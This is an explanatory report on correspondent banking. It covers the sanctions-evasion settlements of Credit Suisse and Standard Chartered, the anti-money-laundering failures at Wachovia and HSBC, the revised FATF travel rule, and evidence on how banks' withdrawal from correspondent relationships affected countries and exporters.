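Credit Suisse already had a system for these payments. Employees replaced Iranian names with phrases such as "Order of a Customer", used abbreviations, or forwarded messages in which an Iranian bank had falsely named Credit Suisse as the bank that ordered the payment. Credit Suisse promised its Iranian customers that a special team in Zurich would check every message before it was sent. It also sent them a pamphlet on how to write their own messages and materials for training other banks.

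One of the correspondents Credit Suisse deceived was the Bank of New York, which was at the centre of the Russian scandal of 1999. Credit Suisse employees believed that the Bank of New York would refuse any Iranian payment from them, even a legal one. One of them wrote that the New York bank probably did not know "where they paid the money to", because the message gave only an account number.

FATF's standard also changed the method at Credit Suisse. From July 2004 a new Swiss ordinance required banks to disclose who was sending a payment, so Credit Suisse banned the phrase "Order of a Customer". It switched nearly all the messages that had used the phrase to cover payments, which still did not show the Iranian names to the New York banks.

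Credit Suisse used cover payments for about 95 per cent of its outgoing customer payments involving Iran, compared with about 60 per cent for countries not under sanctions. A correspondent could not treat a cover payment as suspicious in itself, because most of the bank's ordinary customer payments used the same format.

The settlement also shows how much the payment format mattered. Apart from hundreds of Libyan payments, prosecutors identified 88 payments for people and companies on OFAC's lists. American banks blocked all 20 that were sent as serial payments and none of the 68 sent as cover payments. The payments were not randomly assigned to the two formats, but the most likely explanation for the split is that the filters had names to search in the serial payments and not in the cover payments.

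In December 2009 Credit Suisse agreed to forfeit $536 million, according to the Justice Department's *Credit Suisse Agrees to Forfeit $536 Million*. Half went to the federal government under the bank's agreement with the department. The department dates the main conduct from the mid-1990s to 2006 and values the transactions at more than $1.6 billion.

Credit Suisse decided to leave the business in December 2005. In April 2006, its American securities business approached OFAC about a different set of transactions. The payments case followed in early 2007, after the Manhattan District Attorney's office began to look into several suspicious wire transfers.

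### Standard Chartered hides payments from its own branch

Standard Chartered, another British bank, used its own New York branch as the correspondent for dollar payments from its London office. From 2001, the London office concealed the involvement of Iranian banks in many of these payments.

The deception depended partly on field 52 of the SWIFT message, which names the bank that orders the payment. Standard Chartered's London office first told Iran's central bank to enter Standard Chartered's own identification code there. Standard Chartered later instructed staff in writing to type a full stop in the field if it was blank or named the Iranian bank, according to its *Settlement Agreement* with OFAC. If staff left the field blank, the payment system might insert the Iranian bank's code.

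The omissions affected about 60,000 payments related to Iran, worth $250 billion. Most appear to have been legal. Until 2008 an American licence allowed certain dollar transfers that neither began nor ended in Iran's own accounts in the United States and used an American bank only as an intermediary. Staff in London were supposed to check that each payment met the licence's terms. Because the relevant names were missing, the New York branch could not verify those checks, even for lawful payments.

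In October 2005 Standard Chartered's head of legal and compliance for wholesale banking described the instructions as "a process designed to hide, deliberately, the Iranian connection of payments". The bank stopped this editing in March 2006 and decided in October 2006 to end its Iranian dollar business.

Prosecutors said Standard Chartered handled more than $200 million in illegal transactions for customers in Iran, Sudan, Libya and Burma between 2001 and 2007. The bank agreed to forfeit $227 million in December 2012, according to *Standard Chartered Bank Agrees to Forfeit $227 Million for Illegal Transactions* (Justice Department). A $100 million Federal Reserve penalty brought the settlement to $327 million, according to *Standard Chartered Bank Reaches $327 Million Settlement for Illegal Transactions* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2012).

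This case came to light because Standard Chartered reported it. The bank says an internal investigation led it to approach the authorities, and OFAC accepted the report as voluntary, but the report was incomplete. The Justice Department (2019) told the court that prosecutors later learned of other possible violations from an unrelated investigation. The bank agreed to pay more than $1 billion, according to Courthouse News.

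Standard Chartered's 2020 article warns that banks which strip information from payments face large penalties, and gives BNP Paribas as an example. It cites a March 2014 Thomson Reuters report on the French bank's misuse of "satellite banks" and its possible implications for nested accounts. An extra bank in the chain can make stripping unnecessary. If a sanctioned bank moves money to another bank's account before the payment leaves for New York, the message can name the other bank as the sender.

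### Why the next bank cannot see the change

Suppose the importing firm were under American sanctions, and the regional bank replaced the names of the firm and its local bank with its own. The New York bank would receive a complete message showing the regional bank paying a supplier $40,000. Since banks also buy from suppliers, the payment could look ordinary, and nothing in the message would show that the names had been changed.

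The local bank and the regional bank still have the earlier version of the message, and anyone who compared it with the altered one would find the change at once. But the New York correspondent has only the altered version, and it has to ask the bank that altered the message for any further information.

Careless stripping is easier to catch. Clues include a full stop in place of a bank's name and a customer named only as "one of our clients". American banks learned what some of Credit Suisse's abbreviations meant and began to reject or block those payments. A Credit Suisse employee who had trained at the Bank of New York warned that once that bank had linked an account to Iran, its filter would stop all later payments to the account.

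Sending a payment again can also expose a change to its payment information, because investigators can compare the two versions. In August 2003 Standard Chartered's New York branch had to write to OFAC about a blocked Libyan payment that the bank had sent again as a cover payment. The branch passed on London's assurance that using cover payments this way was against the bank's instructions. OFAC later called this misleading, because many Iranian payments used the same method, and said that a fuller answer might have led it to inquire further.

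These cases do not show how common stripping was, because they leave out any bank that removed names but that prosecutors did not find and that did not report itself.

### The rule since 2025

FATF revised Recommendation 16 in June 2025, after two public consultations that drew more than 300 responses. For cross-border payments between individuals above $1,000 or €1,000, the message should contain standard details, including name, address and date of birth. FATF (2025) also clarified which institution must enter the information and ensure that it remains unchanged. The payment chain now begins with the institution that receives the customer's instruction, which makes it harder for a later company to present itself as the start of the chain.

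Banks must also use tools against fraud and error, such as a check that the recipient's details match the account. These tools could catch a payment to the wrong person, but they apply at the beneficiary's end of the chain, so they would not reveal that someone had replaced the originator's name.

The changes take effect by the end of 2030. CGAP's *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule* describes this as a departure from FATF's usual practice of applying changes immediately. Much of the practical detail was still under discussion in 2026, when FATF consulted until 21 August on draft guidance covering topics such as digital wallets, mobile money and data protection (FATF, 2026).

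Banks have been moving to ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages that divides information into more precisely labelled fields. The IIF (2024), an association of financial institutions, expected ISO 20022 messages to replace the older payment instructions by November 2025.

FinCEN acknowledged in 2010 that differences between message systems could prevent banks from passing on additional information, and Standard Chartered complained in 2020 that the main systems had no agreed format for an address. An address without a country is of little use to a bank assessing country risk. Separate fields make it easier for a computer to detect missing details, but they don't prevent a bank from deliberately entering a false name.

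FATF also applies Recommendation 16 to transfers of crypto-assets, which it calls virtual assets. A blockchain records a transfer between addresses, usually without the names of the people who control them, so the companies handling the transfer have to exchange the names separately. As with a cover payment, someone has to match this information to the value transferred.

### What a complete message leaves out

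Even when a message is unaltered, the New York correspondent still relies on the local bank's checks to establish that the named originator is the real one. The travel rule does not require the message to name the firm's owners, so the firm's name, address and account number could all be correct even if it were a front for someone else.

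## Wachovia and HSBC: penalties for money from other institutions' customers, 2010 to 2012

In the sanctions cases, foreign banks removed names from payments before sending them to New York. At Wachovia and HSBC Bank USA, the correspondents themselves were at fault. Both handled money for respondents in Mexico but left much of it unexamined, and drug traffickers exploited this. Because the traffickers reached the two banks through those respondents, it is unclear whether the settlements of 2010 and 2012 punished the banks for not knowing their customers' customers or for not properly checking the respondents themselves.

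### How Mexican exchange houses used Wachovia

Wachovia, based in Charlotte, North Carolina, had been the fourth largest commercial bank in the United States, according to FinCEN's *Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank* (2010). Its respondents included 13 Mexican *casas de cambio*, companies that exchange currency and send money. The Media Awareness Project's *Wachovia Settles Money-Laundering Case* notes that immigrants had legitimate reasons to use them.

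The exchange houses also served other money businesses, including *centros cambiarios* (another type of currency exchange) and remittance firms. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) describes these businesses as "nested" within the exchange houses' accounts. There were at least two businesses between Wachovia and anyone who handed cash to a nested business.

The investigation began in 2005, when a sniffer dog in Florida detected traces of cocaine in an aeroplane, according to InvestmentNews' *Wachovia will pay $160M to settle 'historic' money laundering case*. Investigators traced wires for the purchase of aircraft back to the exchange houses' accounts. *United States of America v. Wachovia Bank*, a case summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, puts these payments at almost $13 million between 2004 and 2007. The authorities seized more than 20 tonnes of cocaine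 from the aircraft. To Wachovia, a wire for an aeroplane could look much like the importing firm's $40,000 payment for machine parts, since both involved a buyer abroad, a seller in the United States and a respondent's account in between.

Wachovia failed to properly monitor four services, including wires. The figures below come from FinCEN. The first covers only the 13 exchange houses, while the rest include money from other foreign respondents.

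| Service | Amount | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wire transfers | Nearly $374 billion in 2.1 million wires, May 2004 to May 2007 | The main system monitored each respondent as a whole, not its individual wires |
| Shipments of dollar notes | About $10 billion from Mexico, 2004 to 2007 | Wachovia filed one suspicious activity report in five years |
| Cheques scanned abroad and deposited electronically | About six million cheques worth nearly $47 billion, over two years | Wachovia had not written the code to include them in its extra monitoring of cheques |
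| Travellers' cheques sent in pouches | Tens of millions of dollars in consecutively numbered $1,000 cheques | Wachovia filed most of its reports a year late, and some three years late |

The wires averaged about $178,000. A migrant is unlikely to send that much home, although an exchange house might have combined many customers' money into one payment.

Wachovia eventually found more than $1 billion in consecutively numbered commercial cheques from a single customer of one respondent among the cheques it had scanned. The bank could have spotted the sequence without knowing who the customer was.

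### Three hundred alerts a month

Banks use software to flag unusual activity, and an analyst decides whether to investigate each alert. Wachovia set its main system to produce about 300 alerts a month for its international correspondent accounts because it did not have the staff to review more. The team that monitored these relationships had as few as three people when the bank set it up in 2005.

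Even 300 alerts a month were too many for a team of that size. A single alert could cover 30,000 transactions, and the average was 1,400. At that average, 300 alerts contained 420,000 transactions, or 140,000 for each member of a three-person team.

A second system, which covered only wires, sometimes produced as few as 80 alerts a month while Wachovia was processing more than six million wires a month for its foreign correspondents. After the bank removed the caps in April 2009, the number of wire alerts sometimes exceeded 500.

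FinCEN found suspicious patterns among the originators and beneficiaries of the payments, including high-risk locations and transfers with no apparent business purpose. But the main monitoring system was not designed to pick out such details in individual transactions. Most foreign correspondent accounts produced no alerts between August 2007 and August 2008, although many of the account holders had high-risk businesses or locations.

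Wachovia rated some foreign money transmitters "high risk" or "very high risk" but failed to monitor them accordingly. Its customer files also contained clear signs of nesting, so it could have discovered the hidden businesses without sending out questionnaires.

### Warnings and the settlement of 2010

American regulators and drug investigators had warned banks about Mexican exchange houses since the mid-1990s, according to American Banker's *Wachovia Under Scrutiny in Latin Drug-Money Probe*. The Miami New Times reported that Jeffrey Sloman, the federal prosecutor in Miami, claimed Wachovia's executives knew of the risk as early as 1996.

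In 2006 FinCEN and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued new warnings. FinCEN mentioned exchange houses that deposited consecutively numbered payment instruments. From December that year, Wachovia received several warnings about large volumes of consecutively numbered travellers' cheques from Mexico.

Wachovia also had a warning from one of its own employees. Martin Woods, a former British detective who had worked on the Bank of New York affair, discovered that the bank was helping to launder Mexican drug money, according to The Nation's *The Wachovia Whistleblower*. Wachovia also failed to promptly check a backlog of more than 6,700 subpoenas for signs that it should report a customer.

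In March 2010 Wachovia, by then part of Wells Fargo, signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed a charge but would not pursue it as long as the bank met their conditions for a year. Wachovia forfeited $110 million and paid a $50 million penalty to its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). FinCEN also imposed a $110 million penalty but accepted the forfeiture as payment, so Wachovia paid $160 million in total.

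The $374 billion is the value of the wires that Wachovia failed to monitor properly. When the bank later reviewed the exchange houses' activity, it reported more than $8 billion in potentially suspicious transactions, about 2 per cent of that total. Investigators identified at least $110 million in drug proceeds, about 0.03 per cent of the total.

Soon after the settlement, a contributor called Blanchard wrote on the bankers' forum BankersOnline that Wachovia appeared to have "helped launder potentially $400 Billion". Blanchard was counting every poorly monitored payment as laundered money.

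### HSBC gives Mexico its lowest risk rating

HSBC Bank USA acted as correspondent for its sister company HSBC Mexico. In *Levin Opening Statement*, Levin (2012) told a Senate hearing in July that most international banks have an American affiliate, partly to give themselves access to the US financial system. His subcommittee had spent a year investigating the bank, conducting more than 75 interviews and examining over 1.4 million documents. Barker (2012), who summarised the subcommittee's report for Australia's parliamentary library, describes a long history of weak controls that allowed criminals to launder drug money through the US affiliate.

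HSBC Bank USA did not obtain or keep due diligence information on other companies in the group, including HSBC Mexico, according to JD Supra's *The HSBC AML Settlement*. It may have trusted them because they had the same owner. HSBC Mexico knew little about some of its own customers and might not have had a good answer if HSBC Bank USA had asked about them. Its information was particularly poor for a set of dollar accounts in the Cayman Islands, according to Financial Transparency Coalition's *HSBC Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2013). Mexican law prevented most individuals from holding dollar accounts in Mexico.

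HSBC Bank USA also gave each country a risk rating. From at least 2006 to 2009 it rated Mexico "standard", its lowest risk category, according to the Department of Justice. As a result, it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico and its own purchases of more than $9.4 billion in dollar notes from that affiliate.

HSBC Bank USA did not adequately monitor more than $200 trillion in wires from customers in countries that it rated "standard" or "medium" risk, and Mexico accounted for a small part of that total. The figure measures the bank's ordinary traffic, not how much of it was criminal. Under this system, one mistaken rating could remove an entire country's payments from proper scrutiny.

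The rating was hard to defend even then. UNODC quotes an official designation from 2005 that described Mexico as a "high-risk source of money laundering activity". FinCEN and the DEA addressed their 2006 warnings to the financial industry, not just Wachovia. Financial Transparency Coalition's *HSBC Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2012) notes that HSBC had also been in trouble with the authorities before.

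The Sinaloa cartel in Mexico, the Norte del Valle cartel in Colombia and other traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC Bank USA between 2006 and 2010, according to *Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer Speaks at HSBC Press Conference*. Some deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in a day at HSBC Mexico, in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. HSBC Bank USA in New York could see only the quantity of notes that its Mexican affiliate was selling, but the total of $9.4 billion was reason enough to ask where they came from.

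In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, including a forfeiture of $1.256 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Agrees to Pay $1.9 Billion To Resolve Money Laundering Case* (2012). Prosecutors again deferred the criminal case. The settlement also covered illegal transactions for customers in Cuba, Iran, Libya, Sudan and Burma, so not all of the $1.9 billion was for the failures involving Mexico.

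Wachovia had neither admitted nor denied the findings of FinCEN and the OCC, but HSBC accepted as true the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012).

### The case that the banks neglected their direct customers

Prosecutors charged Wachovia with a single count of failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, not with laundering the traffickers' money. Breuer likewise spoke of "stunning failures of oversight" at HSBC, and HSBC (2012) said the investigations concerned "inadequate compliance" with the law.

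On this view, the banks would have been at fault even if every payment had been legitimate, and an examiner could establish either bank's failure without identifying a trafficker. Wachovia limited its alerts to the number its staff could review, and HSBC Bank USA kept no proper file on a sister bank that sent it hundreds of billions of dollars.

The best evidence for this reading is the OCC's *Consent Order for a Civil Money Penalty* (2010). The OCC fined Wachovia $50 million for "reckless" practices, including basing its alert settings too heavily on staffing. The order's findings concern exchange houses, cash, cheques and late reports, and they do not mention drug money or identify the exchange houses' customers.

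Prosecutors also used the charge against other banks. Union Bank of California signed a similar agreement before Wachovia did. In 2011 the US Attorney in Miami, Wifredo Ferrer, announced another with Ocean Bank, a large Florida bank, and compared its case with Wachovia's "similar failures", according to DEA's *Ocean Bank Enters Into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.

### The case that the end customer decides the penalty

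A banker could reasonably conclude instead that a correspondent bank pays when another institution's customer turns out to be a criminal. Wachovia's forfeiture supports this, because the $110 million represented the drug proceeds that investigators found in the exchange houses' accounts. If they had traced twice as much, the forfeiture might have been twice as large, even though Wachovia's monitoring would have been no worse.

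The investigators had also started with the criminals. They found cocaine, followed the money to Wachovia and only then, in May 2007, began a separate investigation of its compliance programme. A bank with equally poor monitoring but luckier respondents might never have attracted their attention. Such a bank would not necessarily have been obeying the law, but the way crimes come to light affects which banks pay penalties.

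FinCEN also gave bankers reason to worry when it wrote that, with proper controls, Wachovia could have collected due diligence information about the exchange houses' own customers, "as available". Even with that qualification, the statement comes close to KYCC.

The written rules had not expressly required this. The duty to ask about nested banks covers only certain foreign banks, and an exchange house is not a bank. FinCEN relied instead on the general duty to assess and monitor correspondent accounts. Its detailed rules on that duty took effect for existing accounts only in October 2006, more than two years after the first of the $374 billion in wires. But Wachovia had been required to have an effective programme since April 2002.

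The prosecutors' account better explains why the banks were liable. Both banks had failed at work that concerned their direct customers, and Wachovia did not act on information in its own files. The bankers' account better explains which cases reached prosecutors and how much Wachovia forfeited.

The two kinds of knowledge are also hard to separate in practice. A correspondent monitors a respondent largely by looking at payments the respondent's customers have ordered. To report that a payment has no apparent lawful purpose, the correspondent needs some idea of who is paying whom and why. That is more than a file on the respondent would contain, though much less than a full file on every customer.

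Neither case shows whether a bank would be penalised for a sound programme that a trafficker evaded, which is the outcome a cautious bank has most reason to fear. The law requires the programme to be effective and reasonably designed, and a gap that seemed reasonable at the time may look careless once investigators find that a cartel used it. A compliance manager who cannot tell what regulators will accept has an incentive to learn far more about the end customers than the rules require, or to close the account.

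Another participant in the BankersOnline discussion had attributed the harsh penalty to poor monitoring and late reports. Blanchard replied that "You don't see Federal prosecution for a mere oversight" and argued that Wachovia had made itself a party to the laundering. That argument goes beyond the charge, which was that Wachovia had wilfully failed to establish an anti-money-laundering programme, according to beSpacific's *Wachovia Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.

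### Bancrédito and the customers of a Panamanian bank

FinCEN again addressed a correspondent's duties in 2023, when it penalised Bancrédito, a bank in Puerto Rico with many customers in Venezuela. The relevant examples in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) involve direct customers of AllBank, a Panamanian bank that moved more than $100 million through its account at Bancrédito between 2014 and 2019. The order does not describe any foreign banks nested behind a respondent.

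One AllBank customer claimed to provide online education but had no website offering any. Public documents indicated that it traded cryptocurrency, and news reports connected it to what later became known as the OneCoin fraud. In 2018, companies in Colombia sent it $970,000 in six wires through AllBank's account. The president of another customer had sued the United States to recover a yacht and an aeroplane that the DEA had seized.

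FinCEN objected that Bancrédito sometimes let AllBank's payments through without any analysis, although the names in them would have led to public information. It did not criticise the bank for lacking a file on every AllBank customer. Puerto Rico's financial regulator had found in 2019 that Bancrédito's due diligence forms on its respondents were incomplete. The bank's compliance staff had also not reviewed the invoices for high-risk payments, and the bank did not compare such payments with the activity it expected.

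This is a narrower demand than KYCC, since it begins with a particular payment and a name that the correspondent already has.

FinCEN announced a penalty of $15 million, but it is not known how much of it related to AllBank. Bancrédito had filed no suspicious activity reports before 2016, and many of the transactions it later failed to report on time involved its own founder or his associates. AllBank was also a poor risk itself. Panamanian authorities seized it in September 2019, partly because it had not complied with Panama's anti-money-laundering laws.

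## Banks close correspondent accounts: de-risking from 2012 onwards

A correspondent that doesn't know how much checking will satisfy the authorities can avoid the question by closing the account. Many banks did so in the decade after the HSBC settlement of 2012. Regulators call it "de-risking" when a bank ends or restricts relationships with whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it. A bank that closes one account because it has found something wrong there is managing its risks. Closure statistics include both kinds of closure, along with accounts that closed because nobody needed them any more.

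### How many relationships disappeared

SWIFT carries most cross-border payment messages, so its data gives the best picture of the decline. CPMI uses this data to publish a count of "active correspondents". If the banks in one country send payment messages to three banks in the United States, that country has three active correspondents there. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020), published in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that the worldwide count fell by about 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose.

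The decline continued after 2018. CPMI (2023) gives the change in each region between 2011 and 2022.

| Region | Active correspondents, all currencies | Active correspondents, US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% |
| Europe except Eastern Europe | −34% | −41% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% |
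| Northern America | −19% | −19% |

Small island countries lost the largest share of their correspondent banks. Melanesia, the part of the Pacific that includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea, lost 63 per cent of its active correspondents and 76 per cent of those that handled dollars. The Caribbean lost 52 per cent of its correspondents across all currencies.

By 2022 every region was losing correspondents more slowly than in 2017, but none had begun to recover. *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), a speech by a senior BIS economist, gives no later regional figures, although he noted that the number of payments had kept rising.

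The count may understate how many local banks lost accounts. If three banks in a country use the same New York correspondent and it closes two of their accounts, the count does not change because the country still has that correspondent.

Customers may have been affected even though payments grew. A payment that once went directly to its destination may now pass through a third country, and SWIFT then carries a message for each stage. Rice and von Peter could not tell how much of the growth came from these longer chains. Outcomes also varied widely by country. Bangladesh lost 30 per cent of its correspondents while the value of its payments quadrupled, according to CPMI. Afghanistan lost 66 per cent, and the value of its payments fell by 84 per cent.

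### Why small, honest banks go first

A correspondent can estimate what a respondent is worth to it each year:

expected profit = revenue − compliance cost − (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Suppose a small, honest bank pays its New York correspondent $90,000 a year in fees. The correspondent spends $40,000 a year on checking the bank and monitoring its payments. There is a 1 in 50,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a penalty of $100 million, which adds an expected cost of $2,000. The correspondent can expect a profit of $48,000. (All the amounts in this example are assumptions.)

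Then enforcement becomes stricter. Compliance now costs $75,000, and a penalty would be $1 billion. The bank is as honest as before, so the chance of a penalty is still 1 in 50,000, but the expected cost of a penalty rises to $20,000. The correspondent now expects to lose $5,000 a year on the account. The table compares this bank with two larger ones under the stricter regime.

| | Small, honest bank | Large, honest bank | Large, careless bank |
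|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Compliance cost | $75,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly chance of a $1 billion penalty | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected penalty | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected profit | −$5,000 | $1,500,000 | $600,000 |

The correspondent keeps the careless bank and drops the small, honest one, although the careless bank is fifty times as likely to cause a penalty. It drops the small bank because much of the compliance work does not decrease with the size of the account. Reading a bank's ownership documents or assessing its home supervisor takes an analyst about as long for a small bank as for a large one.

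The correspondent could raise its fees by $5,000 instead, and many respondents did have to pay more. But this assumes that the correspondent knows how honest the small bank is. If it can't distinguish this bank from others in the same country, it may apply an average risk to all of them. If that average is 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is $100,000 and the expected loss is $85,000. To cover that loss, the small bank would have to pay almost twice its current fees.

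The formula also does not account for a correspondent's ability to reduce the chance of a penalty by monitoring more carefully. Correspondents have this ability because penalties can result from failures in their own controls, as they did at Wachovia and HSBC. However, the added cost of monitoring makes more small accounts unprofitable.

In its 2016 report, CPMI found that correspondents were withdrawing from respondents that did not bring in enough business to cover compliance costs, were in countries that seemed too risky, or had customers the correspondents lacked the information to assess. A small bank in a poor country that serves other small banks could fall into all three groups.

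### Penalties, costs and other causes

The timing partly supports the view that penalties caused the closures. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion in June 2014 for violating American sanctions, after setting aside only $1.1 billion for litigation. The decline then accelerated, with Africa losing 3.2 per cent of its active correspondents in 2014 and 5.8 per cent in 2016. But Latin America and the Caribbean had already lost 4.1 per cent in 2012, even though HSBC did not settle until December of that year.

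Dollar relationships declined the most in many places, but CPMI's data shows larger falls in euro relationships in the Caribbean and in four of Africa's five sub-regions. If banks had feared only American penalties, dollar relationships should have fallen the most there too, although an American fine may well make a European bank more careful with its euro accounts. Still, the pattern suggests that banks were reconsidering whole relationships, and not only their exposure to American penalties.

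In surveys, banks point to the cost of compliance, though correspondents and respondents describe it differently. Rice and von Peter cite a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. About 40 per cent of banks said they ended relationships partly because their business strategy had changed. About a third had ended relationships that were no longer profitable, because of the due diligence required or for other economic reasons, and 22 per cent cited compliance and reputation.

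Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 respondent banks in 28 countries in late 2019. The most common explanation for the account closures, at 37 per cent, was that the business did not justify the cost of additional due diligence. Another 32 per cent blamed stricter enforcement of the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3 per cent cited lower demand from customers.

Both sides may have described their reasons selectively. A correspondent might cite "strategy" rather than admit that it feared prosecution, and a respondent might blame regulators rather than its own weak controls. But both agreed that many accounts no longer earned enough to pay for the checks, which is harder to dismiss. Penalties account for part of that cost, since banks spend more on compliance when they fear a larger fine.

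Uncertainty about KYCC is a plausible cause of the decline in correspondent relationships, but nobody has measured its effect separately. Banks told CPMI it was one of their main reasons for cutting relationships. FATF clarified in 2016 that it did not require these checks, yet every region lost correspondents faster in 2017 than in 2015. This suggests that the uncertainty was not the dominant reason, although banks may not have trusted the clarification or may have needed time to act on closures they had already planned.

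Rice and von Peter used regressions to examine which countries lost the largest share of their correspondents between 2012 and 2018, comparing each country's loss with its growth, trade, size and several measures of risk. Countries that FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than others. In a simpler regression, offshore centres lost 11 points more. Corruption had the most consistent relationship with the losses, although a 20-point increase on their corruption index was associated with losing only about 4 per cent more correspondents.

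The number of years a country had spent under US sanctions did not have the expected effect. Some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents over the period, and others may have had few left to lose. Sanctions matter greatly to particular countries but do not explain a decline that reached almost every country.

This regression compares countries at one point in time, so it can't prove that corruption or poor supervision caused the closures. A corrupt government may also discourage investment and trade in ways the available measures miss. Rice and von Peter call the analysis preliminary. The regression does show that banks did not withdraw at random, and that strong trade and economic growth helped a country keep its correspondents.

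### What happens when FATF lists a country

FATF's public lists offer a better test, because each listing has a known date. Its "grey list" names countries that have agreed to correct weaknesses in their defences against money laundering. If correspondents respond to weak supervision, payments should fall when a country joins the list.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used SWIFT data to test how grey-listing a country affects its cross-border payments. They found that a grey-listed country received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The fall was more likely in payments from countries that also had weak controls. This is hard to explain if the main cause is caution at banks in strict countries, because payments from those countries should then have fallen most. They found little evidence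 of an effect on trade.

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran earlier models that seemed to show FATF listing reduced banks' cross-border liabilities. The effect disappeared when they added more complete data.

Lagarda and Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a larger effect on the flow of money, with banking and capital inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of a country's quarterly GDP after grey-listing. They also compared countries on either side of the cut-off for listing, which should otherwise be fairly similar, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost.

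Of the three studies, this one provides the strongest evidence on cause because of its comparison around the cut-off. The partial recovery is consistent with correspondents being slow to return after they leave, but it could also be explained by investors having found other places for their money. None of the three studies directly measures account closures.

*Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, finds that money laundering risk raised the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. In terms of the earlier formula, the same risk costs a bank more where a penalty is more likely.

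### Exporters whose banks lost their correspondents

The best evidence on how closures affect bank customers comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. Borchert and colleagues asked banks there how many correspondents they had at different times, and mapped the banks' branches. They counted a town as affected if at least one bank with a branch there had lost a correspondent. They then paired each exporter in an affected town with a similar exporter in an unaffected town, from the same country and industry. They followed 23,751 firms between 2011 and 2020.

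In the year of the loss, firms in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than firms in the comparison group. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue was 53 per cent lower after two years. The affected firms eventually sold more at home, but not enough to replace the lost exports. After four years they employed 11.8 per cent fewer people.

A later version compares firms by their main bank instead of their town. Borchert and De Haas describe it in their column *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024). Firms whose main bank lost a correspondent were 5.2 percentage points less likely to export soon afterwards and 19.8 points less likely after four years. By then, their export revenue was 57 per cent lower. Small and young firms suffered most, as did customers of banks that already had few correspondents.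 The two versions' estimates show the same direction of effect and a similar initial size, but differ widely on how many firms had stopped exporting after four years.

The main threat to these results is that the banks that lost correspondents may have had customers whose exports were about to decline anyway. The 2023 study found that exports in affected and unaffected towns had moved in much the same way before the loss, and that measurable features of a town, such as the size of its firms or the health of its banks, did not predict which towns would be affected. These are good checks, although a second statistical method found small differences before the loss. The thousands of firms also depended on only 23 surveyed banks, so a few unusual banks could have influenced the result.

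Some of the lost exports may have gone to competitors in the same country. An affected firm suffered less when many other firms in its industry were also affected, probably because foreign buyers then had fewer alternatives nearby. But *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, version forthcoming in the Review of Financial Studies) finds that countries more exposed to the withdrawal also exported less of the affected products overall, so domestic competitors did not make up the whole loss.

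### The small bank returns through another bank's account

Suppose the small bank in the earlier calculation loses its account at a New York correspondent and opens one at a larger regional bank that has an account at the same correspondent. The small bank's customers can then still send dollars through the New York correspondent, although the small bank is no longer on its list of respondents.

The correspondent now knows less about the small bank, because it no longer keeps a file on it and has to send any questions through the regional bank. Depending on the regional bank's licence, American rules may not require the correspondent to ask whether the small bank uses the account. Latvia's ABLV Bank, for example, moved to nested access.

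The correspondent still gains from the closure, because it has removed an account on which it expected to lose $5,000 and may earn fees on the same payments through a much more profitable one. The danger is greatest if the regional bank is the careless one in the table, because the correspondent keeps that bank as a customer for its revenue.

The arrangement can also work well, because a regional bank may know its neighbours better than an analyst in New York does and can spread the cost of checks over many payments. Rice and von Peter accept that routing payments through countries with large international banks may be more efficient. Whether it is safer depends on how well the regional bank checks the small bank, and the correspondent has to judge that from further away.

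No public data shows how many banks have moved from direct to nested access, but many payments clearly need an intermediary. Rice and von Peter examined almost 46,000 pairs of countries in 2018, using deposits between banks as a sign that one could pay the other. Banks in the sending country had deposits in the receiving country in at least 14 per cent of pairs. In another 74 per cent, a payment could go through one other country, and in 6 per cent it needed two. Eight places could not receive payments in this way.

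Countries also lost direct links about half as fast as they lost correspondents. This suggests that banks often dropped some respondents in a country but kept others. The respondents that kept their accounts could then sell access to those that had lost theirs.

In Eastern Europe and nearby regions, new correspondents partly replaced the old ones. Borchert and colleagues report that banks in the United States and Germany fell from 73 per cent of the correspondents in their survey in 2013 to 60 per cent in 2019, and that the substitution made payment chains longer and more expensive. Russian and Austrian banks gained share, according to *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Slows Down European Emerging Markets*, an article by ZEW, a German economic research institute involved in the study.

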